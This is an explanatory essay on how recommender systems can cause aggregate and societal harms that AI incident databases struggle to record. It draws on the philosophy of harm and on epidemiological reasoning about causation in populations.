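# Societal harms of recommender systems that incident records miss

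## How recommender systems choose content and how AI incidents are recorded

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs, adverts or people, for each user. It usually does this by predicting what the user will do. Social networks, video sites, music services and online shops depend on such software because large platforms hold more items than anyone could look through. Researchers and regulators attribute harms to these systems, including political polarisation and a widening gap in visibility between popular and little-known creators.

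An aggregate harm is one that investigators can establish only by examining many people together. If someone grows a little more hostile to the other party over a year of scrolling, inspecting their feed would not show whether the feed, the news or a relative was the cause. Investigators would have to compare many people to find out.

Public records of harm from AI are organized around incidents, which are events in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. This format suits a delivery robot driving into a bus shelter much better than it suits aggregate harm, partly because of how recommenders work and partly because of what incident records contain.

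### One request to a feed

When someone opens a social media app, the platform's servers first gather candidate posts for the feed. A large platform has far more posts than its models could score at every visit, so quick, rough methods select a few hundred or a few thousand that might interest this person, such as new posts from accounts they follow, posts that people with similar habits liked, and posts on subjects they have watched before. The platform also removes posts that the person has already seen or that break its policies.

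A prediction model trained on records of users' past behaviour then estimates how likely the user is to click on each remaining post, how likely they are to reply, and how many minutes they will spend watching. These estimates forecast behaviour but do not measure whether the user will be glad afterwards to have seen the post.

Several forecasts do not yet give an order, so the system folds them into one score. The simplest way is to multiply each forecast by a weight and add up the results:

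score = (click weight × chance of a click) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (watch weight × expected minutes)

The system scores each post using the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, reply or share, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. This is usually called engagement ranking. The company can estimate the chance of each action from its data, but it has to decide how much weight each action gets in the score, such as how many clicks a reply is worth.

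An example with three posts and invented numbers shows how much that decision can matter. A click has a weight of 1, and each minute watched has a weight of 0.2.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes | Score if reply weight is 1 | Score if reply weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Clip of a political argument | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
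| Cooking video | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

With a reply weight of 1, the cooking video ranks first, then the photo, then the political clip. Raising the reply weight to 5 moves the clip from last to first, even though the posts, the user and the forecasts stay the same. The clip's score is 0.30 plus 0.1 times the reply weight, and the video's is 0.55 plus 0.01 times the reply weight, so the clip overtakes the video once the weight passes about 2.8. Someone looking at the new feed sees the political clip at the top but no sign that anybody changed a setting.

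Real systems have many more parts, but only a few types of parts. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) treats filtering and sorting as the basic operations in all software that determines what people see. A filter keeps the items that meet a condition, and a sort arranges items by a value. For example, a search engine filters for documents that contain a word in the query, then sorts them by a score for how well they match it. Recommenders combine the same operations, with more complex choices at each step.

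The reordering in the example also changes creators' exposure, meaning how often the system shows each creator's items. If 100,000 users have the same forecasts as in the table and each looks only at the top post, the cook gets all 100,000 showings at a reply weight of 1, and the maker of the political clip gets all of them at a weight of 5. If the forecasts are right, the higher weight also raises replies to the top post from about 1,000 to about 10,000. Exposure can also mean how many people in a population use the system and how much they use it, which is closer to the term's use in public health.

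After showing the feed, the system logs how users respond. Ionescu and colleagues distinguish explicit signals, such as likes and ratings, from implicit ones, such as clicks and watch time, which users produce without intending to give feedback. Engineers then retrain the model on the new logs, and the next request uses the updated forecasts. This creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and the recorded behaviour shapes later recommendations. In the invented case, the log now holds 10,000 replies to a political clip and no responses to the cooking video, because the system never showed it to anyone who would look at it. Over many rounds, such a loop can turn a small lead into a large one.

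A change of this sort can have effects beyond the feed. Ionescu and colleagues cite research on Facebook's "People You May Know" feature, which found a drastic increase after the launch in new connections and in triangles, groups of three users who are all connected to one another. Any later analysis of who knows whom on Facebook therefore measured, in part, the effects of the feature. Ionescu and colleagues also list more mundane obstacles to studying these systems. Developers often build and evaluate the component tools in isolation, outsiders seldom have documentation of how the tools fit together, and platforms change the systems so often that a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

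### A form borrowed from air crashes and software flaws

McGregor (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* and said it was modeled on practice in aviation and computer security.

Commercial aviation keeps shared records of accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, and of incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly, but an accident if it burns them. Anyone can search the American records by aircraft, operator, location, weather or phase of flight, so a designer can learn from a failure without repeating it. McGregor partly credits this record-keeping for the safety of air travel, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. It is hard to say how much the records contributed, since aircraft and training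 improved over the same decades.

The idea of giving each incident a shared identifier came from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list assigns an identifier to each publicly disclosed software flaw, so that a bank, a software vendor and a researcher can be sure they are discussing the same one. Other services add information to each identifier, such as a severity score. The list held 141,076 entries in 2020. There was no comparable list for AI incidents at the time, only lists that a few individuals kept in Google Docs and on GitHub.

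Both models work because they record things that are easy to identify. A damaged aircraft is in a particular place at a particular time, and a software flaw is in a particular product, where an engineer can usually reproduce it. McGregor foresaw a difficulty in applying the aviation model to AI. Aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, but AI can turn up anywhere, so the new database would have to include kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. It has included recommenders from the beginning, and Incident 1 is YouTube Kids recommending inappropriate content. Still, that case is much like an accident, because a person can identify the videos that children should not have seen.

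### What a record contains

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to distinguish reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of an event, filed under a single number with all the reports on that event attached. The account has a title, a date and a neutral description of about 500 characters. Separate fields list the system, its developer (whoever built or supplied it), its deployer (whoever chose to use it in that setting) and the harmed party. Editors date the incident by the day of the event. If they cannot find that, they use the day the harm first occurred or, failing that, the day of a legal filing or first report.

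Incident 1145, from the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* listing, shows how editors fill in a record's fields. In February 2025, two lawyers in an American court case reportedly used generative AI to draft a brief with nearly 30 defective or fabricated citations, and the judge fined them $3,000 each. The record is dated 25 February 2025 and includes 26 reports. It lists the system as "large language models" and the developer as "large language model developers", classes that editors can reuse in other records. The lawyers fit the guide's definition of a deployer. The harmed parties include "epistemic integrity", roughly the soundness of what people have to rely on as true.

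The harmed party in an incident record need not be a person. Atherton and McGregor explicitly allow a group, an institution or a social system, so an editor could list public debate as harmed by a recommender. But the editor must first identify an incident, which requires an event with clear limits and a date.

A harm taxonomy is a fixed set of categories for labelling recorded incidents by type of harm, cause or people affected, so that a researcher can find, say, every case of financial loss. The AI Incident Database hosts several, following McGregor's plan for different groups to add their own labels to a shared set of records. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the two most prominent. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University designed one that separates tangible harm, which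 is observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly. The other, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, covers what a system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically, and marks each label as known or potential.

Labelling is slow. In 2024, of more than 750 incidents, the Georgetown taxonomy covered 214 and the other taxonomy covered 188. Labels also vary between annotators, and Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions and examples reduced these differences but did not remove them.

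### Three collections

The AI Incident Database began at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and non-profit groups. Members of the public submit articles, and human editors turn them into incident records. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents earlier in 2026. By late November, incident numbers had reached at least 1836, but the highest number can exceed the true count because editors merge duplicates and retire the spare identifiers.

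The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, takes a more automated approach. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software starts from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related group as an incident (harm occurred), a hazard (harm could plausibly follow) or unrelated. On 10 November 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards. This makes it roughly ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, but does not mean it records ten times as many harms. Hazards make up much of the total, and Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates in the monitor, which tends to treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events.

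AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) grew out of a list that Charlie Pownall, who works in reputation management, was already keeping in 2020. It draws on similar public reports and includes controversies as well as incidents.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 into ten groups, ranging from scams and sexual deepfakes to robot crashes. None of the groups is for recommender systems. This is weak evidence about how much harm recommenders do. Atherton warns that the groups partly reflect what editors chose to research. For example, one large cluster came from a deliberate search of the local press in Kosovo.

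Incident databases do include some recommender cases, often because there is a separate event to record, such as a lawsuit. The OECD monitor classes harm from Meta's recommender systems to teenagers' mental health as an incident, and cites a lawsuit and a settlement among its reasons. Incident 348 in the AI Incident Database, a less clear-cut case, concerns a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to the users who most doubted that the 2020 American election was legitimate. Paeth and colleagues consider it unclear whether the recommendations directly harmed any individual who received them, but they see a considerable danger to society if polarised political debate is itself a harm.

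The database's editors single out recommender systems as a source of diffuse harms, since platforms deploy them globally and they may reinforce existing inequalities or amplify misinformation. The database still indexes these cases, although its editors describe them as perhaps the most difficult to analyse and to compare with others. Their 2024 paper leaves open how a reporting system should handle a harm that is "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level".

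## Individual, collective and societal harm

Paeth and colleagues could not say whether Incident 348, the YouTube election-fraud case, harmed anyone in particular. Viewers sceptical of the election may have got the videos they wanted, and any damage was to the country's politics. Whether that counts as harm depends on how harm is defined and on who or what can be harmed.

### What turns a setback into a harm

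Much legal writing on harm builds on the work of the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg explains that a person has an interest in something when they have a stake in it, meaning that they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. A strong wish alone does not create a stake, so few football fans who have not placed a bet have an interest in the result, even if they badly want their team to win. Harm in the usual legal sense happens when a person, a group or an organisation invades such an interest. An earthquake does not cause harm in this sense, though it can do enormous harm in the everyday sense.

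Feinberg (1984), in *Harm to Others*, set out a further condition. As Cohen (2018) explains in *Harm*, something counts as a harm only if it both sets someone back and wrongs them. One of Feinberg's examples is a person so frail that a sneeze could knock them over. The fall is a setback, but the sneezer has done nothing wrong, so the fall is not a harm in this sense and gives no grounds for a law against sneezing.

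In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) applies to AI the definition of harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. The interest may be physical, psychological, financial, social or legal, so breaching someone's rights can be a harm even if nobody is physically hurt. To establish that a recommender did harm, one must therefore show both that it set back an interest, which is largely a question of fact, and that the setback was wrongful, which can't be determined from data alone.

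Even the factual part is difficult, because a setback is a loss compared with something. Cohen discusses a swimmer who is already drowning when a boat comes by and the person on board turns away. That person has set the swimmer back relative to the normal condition of standing safely on land, but not relative to the swimmer's condition when the boat arrived. A musician whom a streaming service has never recommended is in a similar position. The musician has lost nothing since last month, but may have lost nearly everything compared with an equal share of all recommendations. A claim that the service harmed this musician is incomplete until someone says which comparison is fair.

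### Whose interest suffers

Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm by whose interest is harmed, and illustrates all three with a facial recognition system biased against people of colour.

Individual harm is a wrongful setback to one or more of a person's interests. If a system leads to discrimination against a person of colour, that person suffers individual harm, and one could in principle identify them.

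Collective harm is a wrongful setback to the interests of a group, and it is the sum of the harms to the group's members. The people of colour whom the system treats unfairly suffer collective harm, even if they do not know one another and have nothing in common except their skin colour.

Societal harm is a wrongful setback to an interest of society at large, beyond the sum of individual interests. Everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including white people and people whom the system never scans. Smuha argues that this differs from the interest in not being discriminated against oneself, so counting the people the system treated unfairly would miss it.

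Two more of Smuha's examples also involve both an individual victim and a societal harm. A campaign that uses personal data to manipulate voters harms those voters and damages an election that everyone else depends on. Officials who rely on a system they cannot check may decide one person's case wrongly, and they also weaken the rule of law, which matters even to people who never go to court. Recommender cases can be harder because, as with Incident 348, there may be no obvious individual victim to start from.

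### Three meanings of "aggregate harm"

Smuha classifies harms as individual, collective or societal according to whose interest is harmed, whereas a harm is aggregate because of the evidence investigators need. The term "aggregate harm" covers at least three different things, which must be measured differently.

Small setbacks can add up across many people. Suppose an autoplay setting keeps each of 10 million people awake three minutes longer than they intended. No one is likely to sue over three minutes, but together these people lose 500,000 hours of sleep a night. To estimate that total, an investigator would need the average effect and the number of users. If the company acted wrongly, this is collective harm in Smuha's sense.

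Philosophers usually discuss cases in which the causes are small. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, mentions using plastic bags, driving and eating bluefin tuna, which have a negligible effect when one person does them but do harm when millions do. Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, uses Feinberg's term for this, accumulative harm, and gives the example of car exhaust. No single car emits enough to hurt anyone, but the fumes of many cars can reach an unhealthy level. In the autoplay case, by contrast, the cause is a single decision by one company, and the effect on each person affected is small.

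A second possibility is a bad pattern that exists across a group but not in any one person. Suppose two towns have 20 musicians each. In the first town, every musician gets 50 plays a day. In the second, 19 musicians get 50 plays each and the last one gets 9,050, about 90% of the total. Any of the 19 could compare their plays with those of a musician in the first town and find no difference. An average effect per musician would not reveal this inequality, which exists only in the distribution, so an investigator would need everyone's figures. Smuha counts growing inequality among the effects that go beyond the sum of individuals.

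Finally, harm can affect something that people share. Suppose that over ten years the proportion of citizens who would accept an election defeat falls from 90% to 70%. The people who would no longer accept defeat may feel fine, and even better informed than before. But everyone who depends on elections to transfer power peacefully is now less secure, including people who have never used social media. This is the clearest case of what Smuha calls societal harm. To detect it, researchers would have to ask many people the same question over many years, and they would still have to work out how much recommenders contributed.

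Harm that builds up over time in one person differs from societal harm, although the word "cumulative" is often used for both. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* separates the two. Its example of cumulative harm to an individual is Molly Russell, a 14-year-old to whom platforms showed more than 2,100 items about depression, self-harm and suicide in the last six months of her life. No single item explains her death, but an inquest could study her record, and it found that online content was affecting her badly when she died by self-harm. CFG contrasts such cases with effects on the information environment that all users share, which no inquest into one death could assess.

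### Why affected people seldom complain

Smuha finds that societal harms from AI tend to share several features. They often appear long after people started using the system, which makes the cause hard to trace. They are also less tangible than an oil spill or a forest fire. And they rarely come from a single use. A practice becomes harmful to society because it is widespread or organisations repeat it many times.

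Many people also contribute to these harms, at three levels. Within a system, components from different makers interact. Within a company, different employees shape the result. For example, one team might build the prediction model while another chooses the weights. Across the industry, many companies use similar systems. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, analyses such outcomes, in which uncoordinated acts produce something worse than the sum of the wrongs attributable to each act. One of Kahn's examples is gentrification, where no single newcomer prices out the long-term residents and moving to a cheaper area is not wrong.

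In what Kahn calls compound cases, several causes of different kinds contribute to a harm. Zoning boards, landlords, employers and government rules can together leave single mothers at risk of losing their homes, and there is no good reason to blame one of these and treat the rest as normal background. Political polarisation could well be a compound case, with recommender systems contributing alongside partisan broadcasters and politicians. If so, proving that recommender systems contribute would not show that they are the main cause, or that changing them would solve the problem.

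The last feature of societal harm that Smuha lists is that it fits poorly with individual rights. A right such as privacy or non-discrimination may be relevant, but it seldom matches the societal harm exactly, and often only the person whose right is at stake can invoke it. A generation earlier, Kernohan similarly argued that the main philosophical theories of rights can't justify protecting people from pollution that accumulates from many sources.

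Even where someone does have a right to invoke, Smuha sees three obstacles to a complaint:

- **The knowledge gap problem.** People often do not know that a system has harmed them, and if they suspect it, they cannot prove the causal link. A user whose feed fills with political arguments after a change of weights sees the posts but not the change.
- **The threshold problem.** The harm to one person may look too small to justify the cost of challenging it. This would stop almost anyone from suing over three minutes of sleep.
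- **The egocentrism problem.** People may consent to a practice, or put up with it, because they get something out of it. Someone who enjoys a feed has little reason to object to its effect on public debate.

One user's consent is also a problem for other users, because it affects what they see without giving them a say. Smuha cites work by the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen on how data about one person can help a company target another who never supplied such data. Recommenders do this routinely when they suggest a post because people with similar habits liked it.

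Because of these obstacles, Smuha looks to environmental law, which lets members of the public act without proving that they were harmed themselves. Smuha acknowledges that the analogy with pollution has limits. Inspectors can measure the concentration of a chemical in a river much more easily than the health of a democracy.

### Lawful products and slow damage

*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), starts from the product rather than the victim. It describes what can happen when millions of people use legal AI products. A minor, lawful and commercially sensible design feature can still change what a population sees and does if it affects enough people for long enough. The agency argues that EU rules leave a gap here, and it divides the risks into three types.

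| Type of risk | What the system affects | Example involving a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Which information circulates | A shopping site amplifies misleading reviews |
| Cognitive | How people interpret information over time | Users get used to distorted or extreme accounts |
| Behavioural | What people choose and do | Rankings steer shoppers to a few dominant sellers |

These types are based on the point at which a system acts on people, so a single type can include more than one of Smuha's kinds of harm. Kommerskollegium classes filter bubbles, feeds that increasingly leave out other views, as cognitive risks. Its example is "SkinnyTok", a trend in which users who pause on a weight-loss video soon see more extreme videos about dieting. SkinnyTok might harm particular users, so in Smuha's terms the harm is individual or, added up, collective. The agency also counts epistemic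 fragmentation, in which groups no longer agree on which sources deserve trust, as a cognitive risk. In Smuha's terms this harm is societal, because it arises between groups and damages their shared basis for argument.

Kommerskollegium writes about risks, so it also does not have to decide whether anybody acted wrongly. That makes its category wider than Smuha's, and it leaves more to prove. The agency admits in a footnote that researchers still debate how large effects such as filter bubbles are, although they broadly agree that algorithms influence what people see. Elsewhere it says more firmly that algorithmic systems affect behaviour, and that the remaining question is whether the effects are large and lasting enough for regulators to act. One of its sources is an experiment on 61 million Facebook users that tested messages encouraging people to vote. The experiment is good evidence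 that a platform can influence turnout, but not that engagement ranking polarises anyone.

Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, focuses more on how harm builds up over time. The term "slow violence" comes from writing on environmental justice, where it means damage so gradual and widespread that people seldom see it as violence. Teo applies the idea to the human rights framework and finds such damage at three levels. People become less able to understand what AI systems do to them or to hold anyone accountable. The reasoning behind rights such as privacy and freedom of thought stops fitting the circumstances. Even human dignity, the broad idea on which the framework rests, does not cover some of the new problems.

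In Teo's account, AI damages a shared system of legal and moral protection. Smuha still regards that system as essential and worries mainly that it relies too much on individuals to bring claims, while Teo thinks that its foundations are weakening too. The phrase "slow violence" is a useful reminder that a harm may have no specific date. But it also implies that the change is harmful, which gradual change alone does not show, since many slow changes in how people think and communicate have harmed nobody.

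### A huge scandal with identifiable victims

An AI harm can be national in scale without being an aggregate harm, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows. Paeth and colleagues recount that families were falsely accused of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. They faced a severe financial burden, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned.

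Each of these families was identifiable. An investigator could find out whether officials had wronged one of them by checking that family's file for evidence of fraud, without comparing thousands of families. The false accusations were therefore individual harms, and together a collective harm, but their number did not make them aggregate harms.

Other parts of the scandal could be seen only in aggregate. Showing that the algorithm discriminated requires comparing how it treated different families, so one file could not prove it. If the affair also reduced trust in the state among people who had never claimed the benefit, only a survey could show it. A single scandal can thus involve all of Smuha's kinds of harm, with different evidence for each.

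The main difficulty in recording the scandal in the AI Incident Database was dating it. Paeth and colleagues note that it's unclear when the algorithmic parts of the process came into use or when the harm to the families ended. Editors could have treated each family as a separate incident, but the database has one entry for all of them, Incident 101. The editors did have victims and documents to work from, which Incident 348 largely lacks.

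An aggregate harm can also be small. For example, a job site with 400 users in one town might show better-paid posts to men more often than to women. This would affect few people and would not threaten political institutions. But a woman using the site would see only a list of jobs, and she could not discover the disparity without seeing what the site showed men.

### Can a society have interests?

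Feinberg's definition leads to an objection to the idea of societal harm. An interest is a stake, and it seems that only people (and perhaps animals) can have a stake in anything. "Harm to democracy" would then be shorthand for harm to citizens, and listing it separately would mean counting the same harm twice or counting a harm that nobody suffers.

Smuha replies that societal harm is a distinct kind of harm, and cites in a footnote the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who regarded society as an entity in its own right. A claim this large needs more support than a footnote, but most of Smuha's argument works without it. In the facial recognition example, individuals hold the interest in equal treatment for everyone, and this interest is special because they all hold it at once.

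Feinberg's essay offers material for a more modest reply. It describes pooled interests, which people have when they share a common lot and succeed or fail together. The essay mentions marriages and families, and an electorate is a much looser group, but an election, too, can't be divided among the people who share it. Although a court can repay money to one Dutch family, it can't give a trustworthy election to one voter and not to the rest of the country.

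It may well be true that only people suffer harm, but that would not make the harm visible when people are examined one at a time. Similarly, a traffic jam consists entirely of cars, but inspecting a single car would not reveal it. The objection is about what harms consist of, and the idea of aggregate harm is about how to detect them, so both can be right.

Patterns are harder to defend as harms. In the second of the two imaginary towns, no musician gets fewer plays than anyone in the first, so it's not obvious whom the inequality harms. Someone could reply that listeners have limited time, so the other musicians would have had more plays if the star had had fewer. In that case the harm is a loss to particular musicians. Or someone could say that a town has a poorer musical life when everyone hears the same performer, which damages something shared. If neither is true, calling the pattern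 a harm depends on believing that inequality is bad in itself, which many people do believe but a chart of plays can't establish.

### Can a lawful ranking choice be a harm?

Suppose a company changes its feed to give more weight to replies, and political arguments spread as a result. The company broke no law, its users accepted the terms of service, and people whose cooking videos now rank lower had no right to the top position. If the company wronged nobody, by Feinberg's definition it harmed nobody, even if the country's politics got worse.

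Defining harm strictly matters because many liberals accept John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits the use of power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The more things count as harm, the more a government may forbid. *Needs, harms, and liberalism* calls this a "scope problem": how to restrict what counts as harm enough to protect basic liberties such as freedom of speech. The worry applies to recommenders because choosing which posts to show is close to publishing.

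But lawful conduct can still be wrong. Smuha notes that the law protects people against some wrongful setbacks and not others, and that ideas about harm change over time. Cohen presents the harm principle as a guide to when interference is justified. Counting only existing offences as wrongs would make the principle circular, because legislators using it could never find a reason to ban a form of pollution that was still legal.

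Those who reject the objection still have to say what the wrong is. One suggestion draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Tahzib quotes in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*. Raz holds that denying people what is due to them can harm them, even if they end up no worse off than before. On this view, the streaming service could have harmed the musician it never recommended, but only if it owed musicians some exposure. It isn't clear that it did, because the duty Raz has in mind belongs to governments, which should make sure that people have an adequate range of worthwhile options.

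Another suggestion is that individuals can be responsible as a group when their separate acts predictably combine to cause harm. *Climate Change, Collective Harm and Legitimate Coercion* argues for this view and adapts the harm principle accordingly. The view addresses a puzzle that Kahn describes, in which people seem entitled to protection from a serious and foreseeable harm, yet nobody seems to have failed in a duty.

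Responsibility is easier to assign for a platform's harms than for climate change. Kahn's puzzle arises because drivers or home buyers do not coordinate and have no shared way of making decisions. A company does have a way of making decisions, so it can choose a weight for all its users, test the effects, and change the weight back. If its managers learn that a setting leaves millions of people slightly worse off and keep it anyway, they can hardly excuse themselves by pointing out how little each person lost.

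That argument is weaker if the managers could not have foreseen the effect, or if most users would choose the setting even if they fully understood the effect. It also covers only one company's decisions. Kahn's puzzle applies again when rival platforms, broadcasters and politicians all contribute to a trend across a whole country. Researchers may then establish that people lost something long before anyone agrees on who was at fault, just as rescue workers count the injured after one of Feinberg's earthquakes although nobody is to blame.

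## Why a harm can be clear in a population and unprovable in any one person

Researchers can sometimes work out how many people a recommender has harmed without being able to identify any of them. This happens when the recommender has a small effect on a very large number of people. An invented example shows how this works and which assumptions it depends on.

### A small shift among 100 million users

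Suppose a trait such as hostility towards supporters of the other party follows a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve on which most people are near the average and few are far from it. The standard deviation measures how spread out they are. About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average, and 2.28% are more than two above it. Suppose also that the trait is harmless at ordinary levels but harmful in anyone above the line at two standard deviations. In a population of 100 million, about 2,275,000 people are above that line.

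A platform that everyone uses then changes its ranking, which moves each user up by 0.05 standard deviations. An equivalent shift in the height of adult men would be about 3.5 millimetres. Users just below the line cross it, and the share above it rises from 2.28% to 2.56%. That is about 284,000 more people, an increase of about 12%.

A person fails the but-for test if their harm would probably have happened without the system. Of the roughly 2,559,000 people above the line, 2,275,000 would have been there anyway, and only 284,000, or about 11%, are there because of the change. This 11% is the excess fraction, the share of cases in an exposed population above the number expected without the exposure. Each person taken singly therefore fails the test by a wide margin, although on these assumptions the change certainly put 284,000 people over the line.

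An experiment could still find the shift. Researchers would give the new ranking to one randomly chosen group and the old ranking to another, then compare the average scores. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ shift²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Detecting a shift of 0.05 under these requirements takes about 6,300 people per group.

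| Shift for every user (standard deviations) | Share above the line | Extra people per 100 million | Excess fraction | People per group to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.39% | 110,000 | 5% | 39,200 |
| 0.05 | 2.56% | 284,000 | 11% | 6,300 |
| 0.10 | 2.87% | 597,000 | 21% | 1,600 |
| 0.31 | 4.55% | 2,276,000 | 50% | 160 |

The excess fraction reaches 50% only when the shift is about 0.31, six times as large as in the example. A bigger experiment would measure the shift more precisely but would not make it larger, so it would not help any individual prove harm. Counting the people above the line instead of comparing averages would take about 46,000 people per group, because a count does not record how far each person is from the line.

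### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that everyone moves by the same amount. Suppose instead that 5% of users, scattered at random along the curve, move up by a full standard deviation and the rest do not move at all. The average shift is still 0.05, but now about 680,000 extra people per 100 million are above the line, more than twice as many as when everyone moved equally. Among the susceptible 5%, the excess fraction is about 86%. If investigators could tell who was susceptible, nearly anyone in that group with a harmful level of hostility would have a good case. Some harms may therefore look unprovable in individuals because nobody has yet learned to recognise the victims.

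If everyone shifts equally, the 284,000 are exactly the people who now score between 2.00 and 2.05, but no questionnaire is precise enough to identify them. Even one with a reliability of 0.9, which is good, has a typical error of about 0.32 standard deviations, or six times the shift.

The line is a convenience for counting cases. Hostility probably worsens by degrees, as blood pressure does, and doctors choose a cut-off for high blood pressure for the same reason. If harm is gradual, everyone in the example is slightly worse off, and the figure of 284,000 expresses the total as a number of cases. The example also does not show that the shift was wrongful, a condition of harm under Feinberg's definition.

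Real traits may also not follow a normal curve, especially at the extremes, where the cases in the example fall. Researchers estimating extra cases should therefore use the measured distribution when they have one.

### The 50% rule in court

Civil courts commonly require a claimant to show a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the injury. When the only evidence is about groups, lawyers often use the relative risk, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, explains that a relative risk above 2 implies a probability of causation above 50%, provided the claimant is typical of the people studied. The relative risk in the example is only about 1.12.

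The comment adds that this method gives a lower bound. Even with a relative risk below 2, the probability that exposure caused a particular person's illness may be high, because exposure can harm people in two ways and the excess fraction counts only one.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, divide the exposed people who fall ill within a given period into three types. For some, exposure made no difference to when they fell ill. Others would have fallen ill within the period anyway, but exposure made it happen sooner. The rest would have stayed well throughout the period without exposure. Only this last type counts towards the excess fraction. The etiologic fraction also includes people who fell ill sooner, so it is the share of cases in which exposure played a causal part. A court that wants the probability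 that exposure contributed to a randomly chosen person's illness needs the etiologic fraction.

The two fractions can be far apart. In an example from Greenland and Robins, 24 soldiers exposed to radiation develop leukaemia within 20 years, compared with the 18 expected without exposure. The excess fraction is 6 out of 24, or 25%. If the radiation brought every case forward by five years, it contributed to all 24, and the etiologic fraction is 100%. If it instead caused mutations in six soldiers and did nothing to the others, the etiologic fraction is also 25%. The counts are the same either way, so studying more soldiers would not show which account is right. Researchers would need to know how radiation causes the disease.

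A recommender could work in the first of these ways if hostility was already rising. Suppose everyone's hostility increases by 0.01 standard deviations a month for other reasons, and the ranking change adds another 0.05 at the start. Over the next 20 months, about 1,731,000 people per 100 million cross the line. About 413,000 of them would not have crossed it by then without the change, so the excess fraction among these new cases is about 24%. But the change made all 1,731,000 cross sooner, by up to five months, so the etiologic fraction is 100%.

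How a court would treat people who merely crossed the line sooner depends on how it defines a cause. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts recognise a contributory cause if the event would otherwise have happened later or not at all. On that definition, using the excess fraction as the probability of causation is unfair to claimants. But bringing an event forward by a few months may matter very little. Greenland and Robins recommend measuring the time lost directly where timing is important. For a recommender, this could be the extra months that people spend above the line.

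People who were already above the line before the change belong to neither group of new cases. If the shift was equal for everyone, each of them is now 0.05 standard deviations higher on the scale than they would have been. They could truthfully say that the platform had made them worse, but the increase is so small that a lawsuit would hardly be worthwhile. Smuha calls this obstacle the threshold problem.

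Courts use the 50% rule to decide individual claims. *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases (2014)*, a lawyer's blog post, quotes the American judge Jack Weinstein, who contrasts courts with government agencies, which may restrict a toxic substance even when the probability of a causal link is very low. The AI Incident Database, which is neither a court nor a regulator, also applies a but-for rule to the harms it records.

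### Rose's sick populations

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the same gap between individuals and populations in medicine. His 1985 paper "Sick Individuals and Sick Populations" distinguishes the causes of cases from the causes of incidence. Explaining why one patient has high blood pressure is different from explaining why the condition is common in London and almost absent among Kenyan nomads.

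Rose compared the blood pressures of middle-aged men in both places. Individuals differed by about the same amount within each group, and Rose thought the reasons, mainly genetic, might be much the same. But the whole London distribution was higher. Researchers could fully explain why one Londoner has higher blood pressure than another and still not know why blood pressure is higher in London as a whole.

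The harm from an exposure is particularly easy to miss when everyone shares the exposure. Rose argued that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing sick people with healthy ones would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because the two groups would differ only in susceptibility. A similar problem arises with recommenders in a country where nearly everyone uses them. Comparing heavy users with light users would show the effect of using a feed more, but would miss an effect that both groups share, such as journalists changing what they write to rank higher.

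Comparing countries, or the same country at different times, gives more variation in exposure but creates other problems. Marmot notes in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that researchers traditionally distrust such comparisons because, in a population with many smokers and much lung cancer, the non-smokers could in principle be the ones getting the cancer. Populations also differ in many ways besides the exposure. Rose's reasoning helps researchers decide where to look for a shared cause, but it is not evidence that recommenders are one.

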